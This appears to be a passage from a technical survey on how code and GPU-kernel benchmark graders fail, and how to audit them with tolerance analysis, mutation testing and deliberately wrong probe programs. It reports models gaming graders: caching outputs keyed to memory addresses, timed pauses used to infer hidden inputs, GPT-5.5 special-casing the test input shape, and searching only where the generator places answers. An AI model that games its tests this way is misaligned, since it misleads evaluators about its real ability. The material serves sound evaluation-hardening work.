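**Rotating inputs.** The grader generates several inputs from a secret seed and switches between them during timing. In one array-summing task, the model Qwen3.8-27B wrote a program that cached its result and recognised an array by its memory address and a few sampled elements. The program scored 5309× with fixed inputs and 20× on new ones.

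**Checking the output again after timing.** A grader can catch a program that returns its previous answer by using one input for the warm-up run and others for later runs, then checking the output again after timing. Both steps are needed. Without the second check, the program could return the old answer just as fast and still pass, and if the input stayed the same, the old answer would still be right. A program that remembers several inputs could still save time if the grader reuses one of them, so it's best to have about as many inputs as timed runs.

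**Feedback and the final score use separate inputs.** An agent can ask for a score while it works, but the inputs for the final score come from a second secret seed. In one run, the feedback tool returned only a speedup, so an agent using Qwen3.8-27B submitted code that paused for a time calculated from the hidden input settings, trying to work out the settings from the reported speedup. This gained it nothing because the final inputs were different, and its last program scored about 1×.

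New inputs from the same generator can still share a pattern. In one task, programs had to find the first item in an array that exceeds a threshold, and the generator always put the only such item between 40% and 70% of the way along. Agents could read the generator's code. Twelve final programs, from two of the three models tested, searched that stretch first and looked elsewhere only if they found nothing. Given [9, 1, 1, 1, 8, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] and a threshold of 5, such a program starts with positions 4 to 6, counting from 0, and returns 4 instead of the correct answer, 0.

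These programs were right on every input the generator could produce, so more secret seeds would not have exposed them. Budanaz and colleagues wrote a new generator that agents can't read and that always adds an earlier match. With it, the grader rejected 35 of 84 answers to this task, 33 of them because of the earlier match.

**Limits on plausible speed.** A program that must read a large array can't finish before the memory has delivered it. The test machine's memory delivers at most 5.3 terabytes per second, and the grader flags any run time that would require more than twice that rate. For one gigabyte of data, that means any time under about 94 microseconds. The grader also flags speedups above 2,000× on ordinary processors and above 16,000× on graphics chips. It leaves flagged inputs out of the score, and if it flags all of them, the program scores 1×.

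These limits don't require a known right answer, so they can catch a program that does no work even when the output check has failed, but they catch only extreme cases. For one megabyte of data, the time limit is less than a tenth of a microsecond, and a program that does nothing could easily take longer. The 492.8× result in *PERFOPT-Bench* would have been well below the 2,000× cap. Lowering the cap far enough to catch most shortcuts would risk penalising real improvements, since some programs in *HPCAgent-Bench* reached nearly 100× with better algorithms.

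The grader also scans the source code for signs such as pauses and timer reads. In all, it sent 54 of 10,633 graded submissions to people for inspection.

### Requiring correct answers first

Some speed benchmarks count a program's speed only if it passes all the tests. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this rule in four benchmarks of short Python functions. Under it, a program that does nothing normally gets no score.

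The reply is fair, but the grader is then only as reliable as its correctness check, which can have all the weaknesses of hidden tests. When Budanaz and colleagues adapted tasks from existing benchmarks, they found 18 where an answer that ignored its input had passed.

It also matters which inputs the check uses. Suppose a benchmark tests correctness on short lists, to save time, and measures speed on lists of 1,000 items without checking those outputs. This program would pass and then win:

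```python
def size_switch(xs):
    if len(xs) == 1000:
        return 0
    return max(xs)
```

Using the same inputs to check correctness and measure speed closes this gap, and the four benchmarks that Le and colleagues examined do so. But inputs chosen to test correctness are often too small to reveal differences in speed. The benchmarks supply an optimised solution for each of their 1,538 tasks, and the researchers ran it and the standard solution 30 times each. Only 94 of the optimised solutions, or 6.11%, were significantly faster. The researchers then examined 308 of the others by hand. They found no meaningful improvement in 99 of them, while the other 209 contained changes that could plausibly save time but made no significant difference in the tests.

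Even a check that uses demanding inputs and a strict time limit can pass a wrong program. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, required a correct output on every test and a running time close to a reference solution's. In one task, the program receives a list in which one value fills more than half the places and must return that value. The model Gemma-4-12B submitted a program that looks at up to 64 positions, counts how often each value it finds there occurs in the whole list, and returns the first one that fills more than half. If none does, it returns nothing.

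The program chooses its positions with a fixed formula that depends only on the length of the list. Someone can therefore make it fail on a list of any length above 128 by filling those positions with values other than the majority value. Random tests would almost never expose this, because on a long list in random order, the chance that all 64 positions miss the majority value is less than one in a billion billion.

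Tests can miss programs like this one, so Zhao and colleagues read every accepted submission by hand and did not count the wrong ones as successes.

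## Numerical tolerance and GPU programs that do no work

Two correct programs that output decimal numbers may differ in the last few digits, so the checker usually accepts any answer within a small margin, called the tolerance. If the correct answers are smaller than the tolerance, a program that returns only zeros passes.

Researchers have studied this problem closely for GPU kernels, which are programs that run on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does thousands of small calculations at once. *KernelBench* (2025) introduced the standard benchmark for models that write kernels. Its three main levels contain 250 problems in total, ranging from single operations to whole neural networks. Each problem has a reference solution in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and the model must write a kernel that computes the same function faster.

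### Why two correct kernels disagree

Many kernels use single-precision numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. The chip rounds the result of each step, so the order of a sum can affect its result. For example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

A simple loop adds the numbers in a list from left to right, while a fast kernel usually splits the list among many parallel threads and then adds their partial sums. According to PyTorch's documentation, the same operation may use a different order or precision on different systems, so the reference solution also has rounding errors.

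Rounding can make the results of two correct programs differ widely. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, submitted a textbook matrix multiplication to a KernelBench problem in which each output is a sum of about a million products. KernelBench rejected it because its result differed from PyTorch's by up to 53.5. When they switched to Kahan summation, which tracks and corrects for rounding error, the largest difference fell to about 0.03.

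### The tolerance rule and a softmax of zeros

Write r for a number in the reference output and o for the kernel's number in the same position. KernelBench accepts the output if every position satisfies

**|o − r| ≤ atol + rtol × |r|.**

Here atol is the absolute tolerance, which allows the same error for every value, and rtol is the relative tolerance, which allows more error for larger reference values. KernelBench originally set both to 0.01. A reference value of 50 allows an error of 0.51, or about 1%. A reference value of 0.001 allows an error of about 0.01, ten times the value itself. Setting o to 0 shows that an output of zero passes whenever |r| is at most atol/(1 − rtol), or about 0.0101 with these settings.

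One KernelBench problem asks for the softmax of each row of a matrix, where a row has 393,216 numbers. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

**yᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(x_d)).**

The 393,216 shares add up to 1, so their average is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Checker* that a tolerance of 10⁻² is about four thousand times as large as that average. A kernel that returns all zeros therefore passes every trial.

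Martínez and Sorensen prove that zero is within tolerance of every value that the test could produce. The test inputs lie between 0 and 1, so each exp(xᵢ) lies between 1 and about 2.72, and the sum is at least 393,216. No output can therefore exceed 2.72/393,216, or about 7 × 10⁻⁶.

The same proof works for KernelBench's current tolerance. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) quotes the code, which now uses 10⁻⁴ for single precision but still uses 10⁻² for 16-bit numbers. Even PyTorch's testing function would accept the zeros, since its default absolute tolerance for single precision is 10⁻⁵, according to a table on the blog drisspg (2025).

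Less extreme errors pass too. Martínez and Sorensen found that KernelBench accepted a softmax kernel that skipped half the output positions and another that stored every value one position too far to the right.

A much smaller tolerance would catch these kernels but would also reject correct ones. In the softmax problem the largest output is about 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the absolute tolerance would have to be below that to reject zeros. Even at 10⁻⁴, which is loose enough to accept those zeros, five matrix-multiplication kernels that Martínez and Sorensen tested failed despite following the right method. These kernels used a fast hardware mode that rounds numbers before multiplying them, and all five passed when the researchers switched that mode off.

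In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) defend a tolerance of 10⁻³ by estimating the rounding error in long sums. This error grows roughly with the square root of the sum's length. With a relative error of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per step, a million steps give about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and several such operations in a row can raise the error to 6 × 10⁻⁴.

They also found that false rejections can make a model look better. When they lowered the tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, the share of single-operation problems that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speed relative to PyTorch rose from 0.90 to 1.25. The stricter tolerance mostly removed problems with long sums, on which GPT-5.5's kernels were slow.

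### When the answer hardly depends on the input

The softmax outputs vary with the input, but by less than the tolerance. In other problems, the correct output barely varies. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives two examples of the kinds of problem it removed from KernelBench before using it.

When a task takes the mean of a softmax over the same dimension, the d softmax outputs add up to 1, so their mean is 1/d for any input. A kernel can therefore correctly return 1/d without reading its input. A kernel that returns 0 is wrong, but it passes whenever d is at least 100 if the absolute and relative tolerances are both 0.01.

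The other is relu(x − 2). The function relu replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − 2 is negative and the answer is 0. A kernel that always returns 0 is exactly right on every such test, so no tolerance would catch it. For x = 3, however, it returns 0 instead of 1.

More random trials can't help in any of these cases. Inputs between 0 and 1 never expose the zero softmax or the zero relu(x − 2), just as the shuffled lists never exposed the length-keyed program. No trial can expose the kernel that returns 1/d, because it has no fault.

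Averages cause a related problem, because the average of many random numbers is almost the same every time. One KernelBench problem, hinge loss, compares about a billion predictions with labels of +1 or −1 and returns a single average. A kernel by the model Kimi K2.6 matched the labels to the wrong axis of the prediction table, and it passed because the error hardly changed the average. With random predictions between 0 and 1 and equally common labels, that average is always close to 1. If both tolerances were 0.01, a kernel that returned 1 without reading its inputs would also pass.

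METR removed 45 of the 250 problems, using filters for outputs between −0.01 and 0.01, outputs that hardly changed from one random seed to another, and outputs that were nearly uniform. METR also repaired some averaging problems by varying the spread of the inputs, so that the average changed from test to test.

Sometimes a model takes advantage of the narrow range of inputs. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had solved a relu problem with a kernel that works like this:

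```python
def relu(x):
    if x.shape == (4096, 393216):
        return x
    return real_relu(x)
```

The shape in the second line is the test input's shape. All the test values were between 0 and 1, where relu leaves a number unchanged, so returning the input was correct and the kernel scored a 374x speedup. Testing other shapes would not have revealed the problem, because the kernel runs a proper relu on them. The researchers exposed it by keeping the shape and making the values negative.

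*KernelBench-Verified* applies this idea to the whole benchmark. It runs each kernel on the original inputs, then on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, with a tolerance of 10⁻³. For 35 of the 250 problems, at least one of seven models wrote a kernel that passed on the original inputs but failed the extended test.

Multiplying the inputs by 3 also exposes the kernel that returns 0 for relu(x − 2), since some inputs are then above 2. But none of the four versions exposes the kernel that returns 0 for softmax, because even with inputs up to 3, no softmax output can exceed about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is well below the tolerance.

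### Measuring a checker with injected faults

These examples show that KernelBench's check can fail, but not how often. Du and colleagues estimate this with mutation analysis, a software engineering method about fifty years old. Researchers make copies of working programs, introduce one small change into each copy, and count how many of these faulty copies, called mutants, a test suite detects.

The researchers started with working kernels for 188 KernelBench problems, written by a language model and checked automatically against the official references. They then applied 124 fixed rules for changing the code, such as turning a plus into a minus or starting a loop at 1 instead of 0, at every place where a rule applied. This produced 10,303 mutants. The researchers discarded 1,594 that did not compile and 456 that duplicated another mutant or did the same as the original, which left 8,253.

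The researchers counted a mutant towards the score only if they had a witness for it, which is a valid input on which the mutant fails. They required a witness because some code changes are harmless. A change might only reorder independent pieces of work, which leaves the output correct on every input, or it might write to unused memory, which comparing outputs can't detect. If such mutants counted, even a perfect test suite would appear to miss faults.

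For 7,384 mutants, at least one input was known to expose the fault. The official check, which tries five random inputs per problem, detected 6,136 of these mutants and missed 1,248, or 16.9%. The other 869 mutants may be harmless, or they may have faults that no known input exposes. Counting all of them as missed faults would raise the miss rate to 25.7%.

The miss rate depends heavily on the kind of fault. This breakdown covers 7,362 of the mutants:

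| Kind of fault | Example | Mutants | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A plus becomes a minus | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Two axes of a table change places | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Ties go to a different item | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | A loop leaves out the last item | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | Threads no longer wait for each other | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | The kernel stores a result in 16 bits | 271 | 78.6% |

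Random inputs expose most arithmetic faults because a mistake such as a wrong sign changes almost every output. Tests often miss boundary faults because the official input sizes divide evenly into the blocks that a GPU processes, so the code for leftover items never runs. Synchronisation faults cause errors only when one thread gets ahead of another, which rarely happens in the official tests.

Precision faults go undetected because the errors they cause usually fall within the tolerance. Storing a result in 16 bits usually changes it by much less than 1%, but the common 16-bit format can't hold numbers above 65,504, so a kernel that passes can fail badly on larger values. Precision faults have the highest miss rate, but there are few of them. Boundary faults account for the most misses, about 400 of the 1,248.

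The 16.9% applies to KernelBench's older tolerance of 10⁻². A stricter tolerance would catch more. On a larger set of mutants that included whole neural networks, *KernelBench-Verified* detected 8.5 percentage points more than the official check, with 4.5 points coming from the tighter tolerance and 4.0 from the new inputs. Multiplying the inputs by a constant doesn't change their shape, so it can't expose a boundary fault that appears only at other sizes.

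The mutants are also simple kernels with small mistakes, whereas models write heavily optimised kernels. As a check, the researchers had a language model write optimised kernels for 60 problems. Of the three that were wrong, one didn't compile and the other two had faults of kinds that the mutation rules cover, but two faults are too few to show that the mutants resemble the mistakes models make. The rules also don't produce deliberate shortcuts such as GPT-5.5's relu, so a high mutation score doesn't guarantee that a checker will reject such shortcuts.

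### Why harsher inputs can reject correct kernels

Larger or stranger inputs may expose more faults, but they also increase the rounding differences between correct kernels. Suppose two correct kernels add up a list whose positive and negative numbers nearly cancel. The true sum is close to 0, and the kernels' results differ by 0.0001, well within a tolerance of 0.01. If every input is multiplied by 300, the difference grows to about 0.03. The true sum is still close to 0, so the allowed error is still about 0.01 and the checker rejects one of the correct kernels.

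If all the numbers are positive, nothing cancels, so the sum grows along with the rounding error. The allowed error grows too, because the tolerance is relative. Large inputs with the same sign are therefore much safer than large inputs with mixed signs. In one of the researchers' examples, which summed 4,096 terms, scaling mixed-sign inputs up by a factor of 300 caused a false rejection.

*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) proposes fuzzing, which tests a program on many automatically generated inputs. On the paper's own 24 kernels, fuzzing caught all 9 faulty ones and passed all 15 correct ones. Du and colleagues rebuilt the method from the paper's description, using input sizes that ranged over a factor of a million. Their version rejected correct kernels 107 times.

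Since the paper came without code, the 107 false rejections may partly reflect how they rebuilt it. They had made such a mistake before, in an early test of *KernelBench-Verified*, when they guessed that it used inputs around 10,000. With those inputs it rejected correct kernels, but its actual inputs are far smaller and don't cause this problem. A test author can avoid both errors by first running each new input on several kernels known to be correct and discarding it if any of them fails.

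Even the reference solutions fail this kind of check on two KernelBench problems, both of which are whole neural networks. Du and colleagues ran these solutions in both single precision and double precision, which keeps about 16 digits. The results differed by more than the benchmark's tolerance at 352 positions in one problem and 9,379 in the other, so the check cannot meaningfully grade any single-precision kernel on these problems.

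### Two chosen inputs instead of five random ones

The researchers recorded in a large table which inputs exposed which mutants. They could then repeatedly choose the input that exposed the most mutants not yet covered.

| Inputs per problem | Mutants detected | Detected among held-out mutants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 chosen | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| 2 chosen | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| 3 chosen | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| 5 chosen | 100.0% | 96.6% |
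| 5 random (official) | 83.1% | 82.9% |

The middle column overstates how well the chosen inputs work, because the researchers used the same mutants to choose the inputs and to score them. For the last column, they chose inputs using half of each problem's mutants and scored them on the other half. Two chosen inputs still did much better than five random ones. But the held-out mutants came from the same 124 rules, so the result doesn't show how well the inputs would detect a new kind of fault.

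The best pairs usually combine an ordinary random input with one aimed at a particular weakness. The random input is needed because 90 mutants failed only on ordinary random inputs. If the targeted input is mostly zeros, for example, a kernel that reads the wrong position usually reads another zero and returns the right answer.

Test authors can benefit from just part of the table. Du and colleagues asked a language model to write inputs for 1,154 mutants that had survived the official check. With only a warning that the tests might miss subtle bugs, the model exposed 42.9% of them. With a list of fault types and a guide to safe input sizes, it exposed 61.0%, though it also had more attempts. When it was shown where the code had changed, it exposed fewer, 57.3%, apparently because it fitted its inputs too closely to the examples it saw.

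### Stricter checks on kernels that models wrote

Shah and Shrestha (*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, 2026) tested kernels written by models instead of injecting faults. They took 2,638 kernels from a public collection that lists a speedup for each one. They treat a listed speedup as evidence that the collection's own grader had accepted the kernel. Their verifier has twelve checks, ten of which apply to these kernels. The checks cover other input shapes, very large and very small values, number formats, and whether a kernel gives the same answer each time it runs.

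Of the 2,638 kernels, 62.1% failed at least one of the verifier's checks or didn't run. KernelBench's older check accepted 1,487 kernels (56.4%) that failed the verifier, and rejected only 14 that passed it. With KernelBench's newer tolerance of 10⁻⁴, its check still accepted 1,263 kernels that failed the verifier.

Many of the failures involve inputs that KernelBench never tests. One check places infinities and NaN values ("not a number", the result of 0/0, for example) in the input. The reference passes these values through to its output, but 868 of the kernels handled them differently, for instance by returning an ordinary number. Shah and Shrestha count this as a fault because the kernels are meant to replace the PyTorch code exactly. Engineers also rely on NaN values to notice when training has gone wrong.

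Zhang and colleagues count as a hack a GPT-5.5 kernel that multiplies numbers in sequence and stops once the product reaches 0. Someone who uses the kernel only on ordinary numbers might disagree, because the product then stays 0 and the result is correct. The kernel goes wrong only if an infinity or NaN comes later. Without the check for infinities and NaNs, the share of kernels that fail Shah and Shrestha's verifier drops from 62.1% to 42.9%. That is still high, and it includes clear errors, such as a kernel that returns NaN when its input contains the ordinary number 1,000,000.

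Shah and Shrestha also examined 31 disputed cases by hand. They judged 16 to be plainly broken, 8 to depend on the tolerance, and 7 to be outside the scope of the audit. Because they picked cases from every type of failure, these proportions don't apply to all 1,487, but the results suggest that not every disputed kernel is wrong.

While measuring how well models write kernels for 60 KernelBench problems in a 16-bit format, Agarwal and colleagues found two faulty softmax kernels in their own results. One wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a speedup of 283 times. The other did real work but solved a different problem, applying softmax to pieces of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1.

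Nobody had trained the models in this study to raise their benchmark scores, so such errors can arise without that pressure. The researchers noticed the 283-fold speedup because it was physically impossible. The other kernel's 1.741-fold speedup was plausible, and for two days they believed it was their best result. KernelBench's separate cheating check looks for calls to ready-made library functions, and neither kernel made any.

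The earliest of these audits is in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). Zhu, Jin and colleagues noted that KernelBench changes the numbers in its test inputs but never the inputs' shapes or memory layout. They retested kernels from Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer, an automated kernel-writing system, and found that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points.

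### What each percentage measures

| Study | What the researchers counted | When it counts as wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 7,384 kernels with one injected fault each | It fails KernelBench's own rule on some valid input | The official check accepts 16.9% |
| Shah and Shrestha | 2,638 kernels that models wrote | It fails any of ten checks or doesn't run | 56.4% pass KernelBench's check but fail this one |
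| Zhu and colleagues | Kernels from one automated system | It fails with other shapes or memory layouts | The share of correct kernels is 31 points too high |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 60 problems | The checker accepts all zeros | 4 problems in a 16-bit format, 2 in single precision |

The 16.9% is a false acceptance rate, because every kernel in the count is wrong, but the 56.4% is a share of all the kernels in a collection, right and wrong, so the two aren't directly comparable. A comparable rate uses only the 1,639 kernels that failed Shah and Shrestha's verifier. KernelBench's check accepted 1,487 of them, a false acceptance rate of about 91% by the verifier's standard.

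Two differences between the studies help explain the gap between 16.9% and 91%. Shah and Shrestha's kernels had already passed one grader, which had presumably removed the obvious failures, while the injected faults included many that almost any test would catch. Their verifier is also stricter than KernelBench, whereas Du and colleagues count a fault only if it breaks KernelBench's rule on some input.

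The studies also disagree about whether a kernel must work on different input shapes. Zhu and colleagues count a kernel as wrong if it fails on another shape, while Zhang and colleagues deliberately keep the shape fixed because programmers often make a kernel faster by writing it for one size. For example, one GPT-5.5 kernel handles exactly 64 channels, which lets the compiler prepare all the steps in advance, and it runs 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch.

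This choice can decide the result. Shah and Shrestha tested 213 kernels from the archive of the same Sakana AI system that Zhu and colleagues had examined. Excluding failures in number formats the kernels were never meant to support, 43 were faulty. Of those, 37 failed on a new shape, and only one failed the check that varied the numbers. Whether the other shape failures are errors depends on the specification. A kernel that handles only one size is wrong if the problem is to compute the softmax of any matrix, but it may be correct if the problem specifies that size.

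### What has been fixed

KernelBench's developers have lowered the tolerance for single precision and repaired many of the benchmark's tasks since these flaws became known. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes removing sequences of operations that cancelled out, such as a softmax applied after an average, which always returned 1. The developers also added a tool that draws inputs from a wider range of distributions, but test authors have to switch it on.

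Martínez and Sorensen found that the zero softmax still passed in version 0.1. One change in that version may make such cases worse. The developers enlarged many problems so that kernels would run long enough to time reliably, but softmax outputs get smaller as the rows get longer.

Zhang and colleagues also found three problems whose correct answer is always zero. One of them replaces positive numbers with 0 and then negative numbers with 0, so every output is 0. GPT-5.5 detected this in all three and returned zeros, with speedups of up to 235 times. Its kernels were correct, so the researchers removed the problems from the benchmark.

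A checker can avoid the softmax failure by measuring error relative to the size of the whole output. Agarwal and colleagues take the square root of the sum of squared errors, divide it by the square root of the sum of squared reference values, and require a result below 0.02. An output of all zeros scores 1, however small the correct values are. The method can't be used when the correct output is all zeros, because it would divide by zero. Agarwal and colleagues also check properties that the correct output of a given operation must have. For example, each softmax row must add up to 1, and neither of their two faulty kernels met this requirement.

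*MKEvolve* (2026), which presents a system for writing kernels, suggests setting a separate tolerance for each operation. It runs a correct version 20 times, records the errors, and sets the tolerance slightly above the largest error. It also checks intermediate results, so a later step can't hide an earlier mistake. *KernelBenchX* (2026) keeps fixed tolerances for most tasks but adds a second set of inputs in which about one number in a thousand is 50 times larger than usual.

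*robust-kbench*, a hardened benchmark that Lange and colleagues released in 2025, tightens the rules on input shapes and timing and uses language models to screen kernels for errors. Shah and Shrestha point out that these models can also accept wrong kernels, so someone has to measure their false acceptance rate.

Martínez and Sorensen argue for mathematical proof instead of more tests. With the help of AI agents, they wrote kernels for all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation problems, with computer-checked proofs that each kernel computes the right function. For 14 kernels, the proof covers the exact output, including rounding. For the other 86, including softmax, it shows that the method is right but does not limit how large the rounding error can be. A softmax kernel that returned only zeros could not be proved correct this way, but someone who needs accurate results must still measure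 the error and decide how much to allow.

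## Testing a grader with deliberately wrong programs

The softmax kernel that returns only zeros is a good test of a grader because it is plainly wrong, and any grader that accepts it must be at fault. A shortcut probe is a deliberately wrong program submitted for this purpose. Mutation analysis makes thousands of small mechanical changes, whereas each probe targets one weakness, such as a grader that never checks the output.

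### The procedure

An audit with probes takes six steps.

1. List the ways in which the grader might fail, and write a probe for each.
2. Find an input on which the probe gives a wrong answer, and make sure the specification allows that input. For the constant, lookup and length-keyed programs in the largest-number task, [2, 5, 1] is enough. A lookup program usually fails if you slightly change an input it recognises, as Yao and colleagues suggest.
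3. Collect several correct programs that work in different ways. One might loop through the list, another might sort it and take the last item.
4. Decide which verdict each program should get before running the grader. In *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in professional engineering software, the task authors label the test submissions and a second person reviews the labels without relying on the grader's output.
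5. Submit every program the way a real submission arrives, and record the reason for each rejection.
6. Report how many of the wrong programs the grader accepted and how many of the correct ones.

Accepting a probe doesn't show that a grader is faulty unless some input makes the probe give a wrong answer. People tend to skip the second step, finding such an input, because the probe looks obviously wrong. But a correct program can look wrong too. For example, a kernel that returns 1/d for the mean of a softmax over d elements ignores its input values, yet it is correct because the softmax outputs always sum to 1.

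The reason for a rejection matters because a grader can reject a probe by luck. If a length-keyed program contains a typing error and crashes, its rejection shows only that the grader detects crashes. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the reasons for 14 control programs, which were tried on two of the benchmark's 32 tasks in speeding up scientific programs. The six valid programs passed, and the eight invalid ones each failed on the check that they violated. One of these left out a required second solution and failed a check on the size of the output. Four others changed how a language model computes attention, the step that relates the words of a text to each other. They passed the tests of that component and failed only when the grader ran the whole application, so a grader with component tests alone would have accepted half of the invalid programs.

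### Why the audit needs correct programs too

A grader that rejects everything gets a perfect score on shortcut probes. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026), a study of graders of the kind used in RLVR, reports a similar case. In one test, Ray gave jsonschema, an open-source validator, 80 wrong tool calls (structured requests that a model writes to run other software). It accepted none, but it had failed to parse any of them, so it never judged their contents. The set included no correct tool calls. If it had, they might also have failed to parse, which would have exposed the problem.

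Testing a grader with one correct program is not enough, because that program is usually the reference solution, which the grader's author used to produce the expected outputs. Another correct program may be rejected because it formats its answer differently. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks that use web services, gives the example of a text comparison that rejects "48,210" because the stored answer is "48210".

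If the auditor submits W wrong programs and the grader accepts w of them, and submits C correct programs and the grader accepts c, the two figures to report are:

**false acceptance rate = w / W  and  correct acceptance rate = c / C.**

A grader's verdicts are informative only if it accepts correct programs at a much higher rate than wrong ones. A grader that tosses a coin accepts about half of each group, and one that accepts everything has a 100% acceptance rate for both.

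Correct submissions can also expose a bad scoring formula. In the signal-cleaning task that Farahbakhsh and colleagues examined, the true signal's low score revealed that the formula was flawed.

### A list of probes

These eight probes suit most graders. The middle column shows how each might look in the largest-number task.

| Probe | Example | What an acceptance shows |
|---|---|---|
| Empty submission | A file with no code | The grader treats a missing answer as a pass |
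| Constant program | Returns 7 for every list | The grader ignores the output, or one answer satisfies every test |
| Random output | Returns a random number | The grader ignores the output, or accepts far too wide a range |
| Lookup of the public examples | Returns the sample answers, and 0 for any other list | There are no hidden tests, or they repeat the public ones |
| Length-keyed branch | Returns the number of items | In the tests, the length gives away the answer |
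| Unchanged starting code | The file that came with the task, unedited | The tests don't check what the task asked for |
| Partly removed solution | Looks at every item except the last | The tests miss part of the specification |
| Correct program for another task | Returns the smallest number | The tests check that code runs, but not what it does |

Almost any grader that compares outputs will reject the first few wrong programs. A program that outputs random answers should be submitted several times, since it can pass a few yes/no tests by luck. If it keeps passing a task with billions of possible answers, luck is not a plausible explanation.

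The partly removed solution is usually the hardest to catch because it is right on so many inputs. A program that should find the largest number in a list but skips the last item fails only when the largest number comes last. In a list of 1,000 different numbers in random order, that happens one time in 1,000, so a suite of 20 such lists would usually miss the fault. Adding the list [1, 2] to the suite would catch it.

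Another useful wrong program is a correct solution to a different task. It compiles, runs without errors and stops in reasonable time, so a grader can reject it only by testing whether it does the assigned task.

### A worked audit

Here are three possible graders for the largest-number task. The first has ten hidden tests, each a list of the numbers 1 to n in random order, with n = 10, 20 and so on up to 100. The second, a runtime-only grader, runs the program on the same ten lists and checks only that it finishes in time without an error. The third generates 20 lists after the program is submitted, with random lengths from 1 to 1,000 and random values between minus one billion and one billion. It gets the expected outputs from a reference solution.

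The audit submits the correct program and the three shortcuts from the first section. The two lists that the lookup program stores are the public examples.

| Program | Output for [2, 5, 1] | Hidden shuffled lists | Runtime-only | Fresh random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Constant | 7 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Lookup | 0 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Length-keyed | 3 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
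| **Wrong programs accepted** | | **1 of 3** | **3 of 3** | **0 of 3** |

The top row is the same for all three graders, so an author who tried only the correct program would have no reason to prefer one over another.

The first grader's single mistake must come from the lists, since the grader does compare outputs. Otherwise, the constant program would have passed. The lookup program fails here only because it stores the public examples and not the hidden ones.

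The runtime-only grader accepts all four programs because it accepts any program that runs. The third grader almost certainly rejects all three shortcuts on the first list, which is a good result but doesn't show that it would reject other shortcuts.

### When doing nothing passes

The easiest way to test a grader is to submit a program that does nothing. This has exposed a flaw in at least one well-known benchmark, τ-bench, which tests AI agents on customer-service requests such as changes to an airline booking. Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of its airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks are impossible by design. For example, a customer might ask to change a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse, but the grader only checks that the booking database has stayed the same. An agent that returned empty responses therefore scored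 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o that tried to help the customers scored 35%.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) tested the same scorer with other probes. A recorded run that had passed was submitted three times, once unchanged, once with a corrupted entry written to the database, and once with a wrong answer for the customer. The scorer gave the unchanged run a 1 and the other two a 0. These probes show that the scorer checks outcomes, but they could not show that the correct outcome on more than a third of the airline tasks is to leave the database unchanged. Someone who had tried only these probes would have concluded that the scorer was sound.

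Their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, did much worse. Its tasks ask an agent to download trade records page by page, remove duplicates and submit a clean set with a report on the work. The scorer judges correctness by checking that the number of records matches the number stated in the agent's report. It never compares the records with the true ones. An empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648 out of 1, and a file of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct file. When the researchers submitted the correct records with a report that contradicted them, the score fell by 0.398, which would put the correct records below the empty file.

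They also tested BFCL, a benchmark that checks whether a model writes function calls correctly. For each of 400 entries, they submitted the correct call and four bad ones, including one with empty arguments. The scorer accepted all 400 correct calls and rejected all 1,600 bad ones.

In code security, the equivalent of a program that does nothing is one that refuses every request. No attack on it can succeed, so a grader that only runs attacks would rate it as perfectly secure. Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A.S.E 2.0*, built a benchmark of 145 tasks from real security flaws, in each of which a model has to rewrite a missing piece of code. Each task has tests of normal behaviour and a working attack. For each task, the researchers also wrote a program that refuses every request. The tests of normal behaviour now reject all 145 of these programs, but only because the researchers strengthened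 the tests for six tasks.

The opposite control used the original code, with its flaw still in it. This code passes the tests of normal behaviour on all 145 tasks, but the attack succeeds against it. So each half of the grader, the behaviour tests and the attack, rejects a program that the other half would accept. To check for false rejections, a reviewer wrote a secure solution to each task before seeing the official fix. The grader accepted 143 of the 145 solutions.

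An empty submission can be correct. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a benchmark in which agents make a series of changes to a code base, includes one among its correct controls. At that step the code already met the new requirement, so the grader was right to pass a submission that changed nothing.

### Half a solution, and somebody else's

In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) used the last three probes in the list on real code. They started with 72 changes that developers at a company had made with an AI coding assistant. Each change came with two graders. In the first, an AI agent checks about ten conditions, for instance that the program counts a failed read separately from a failed delete. The second runs one or two test commands taken from the developer's session with the assistant.

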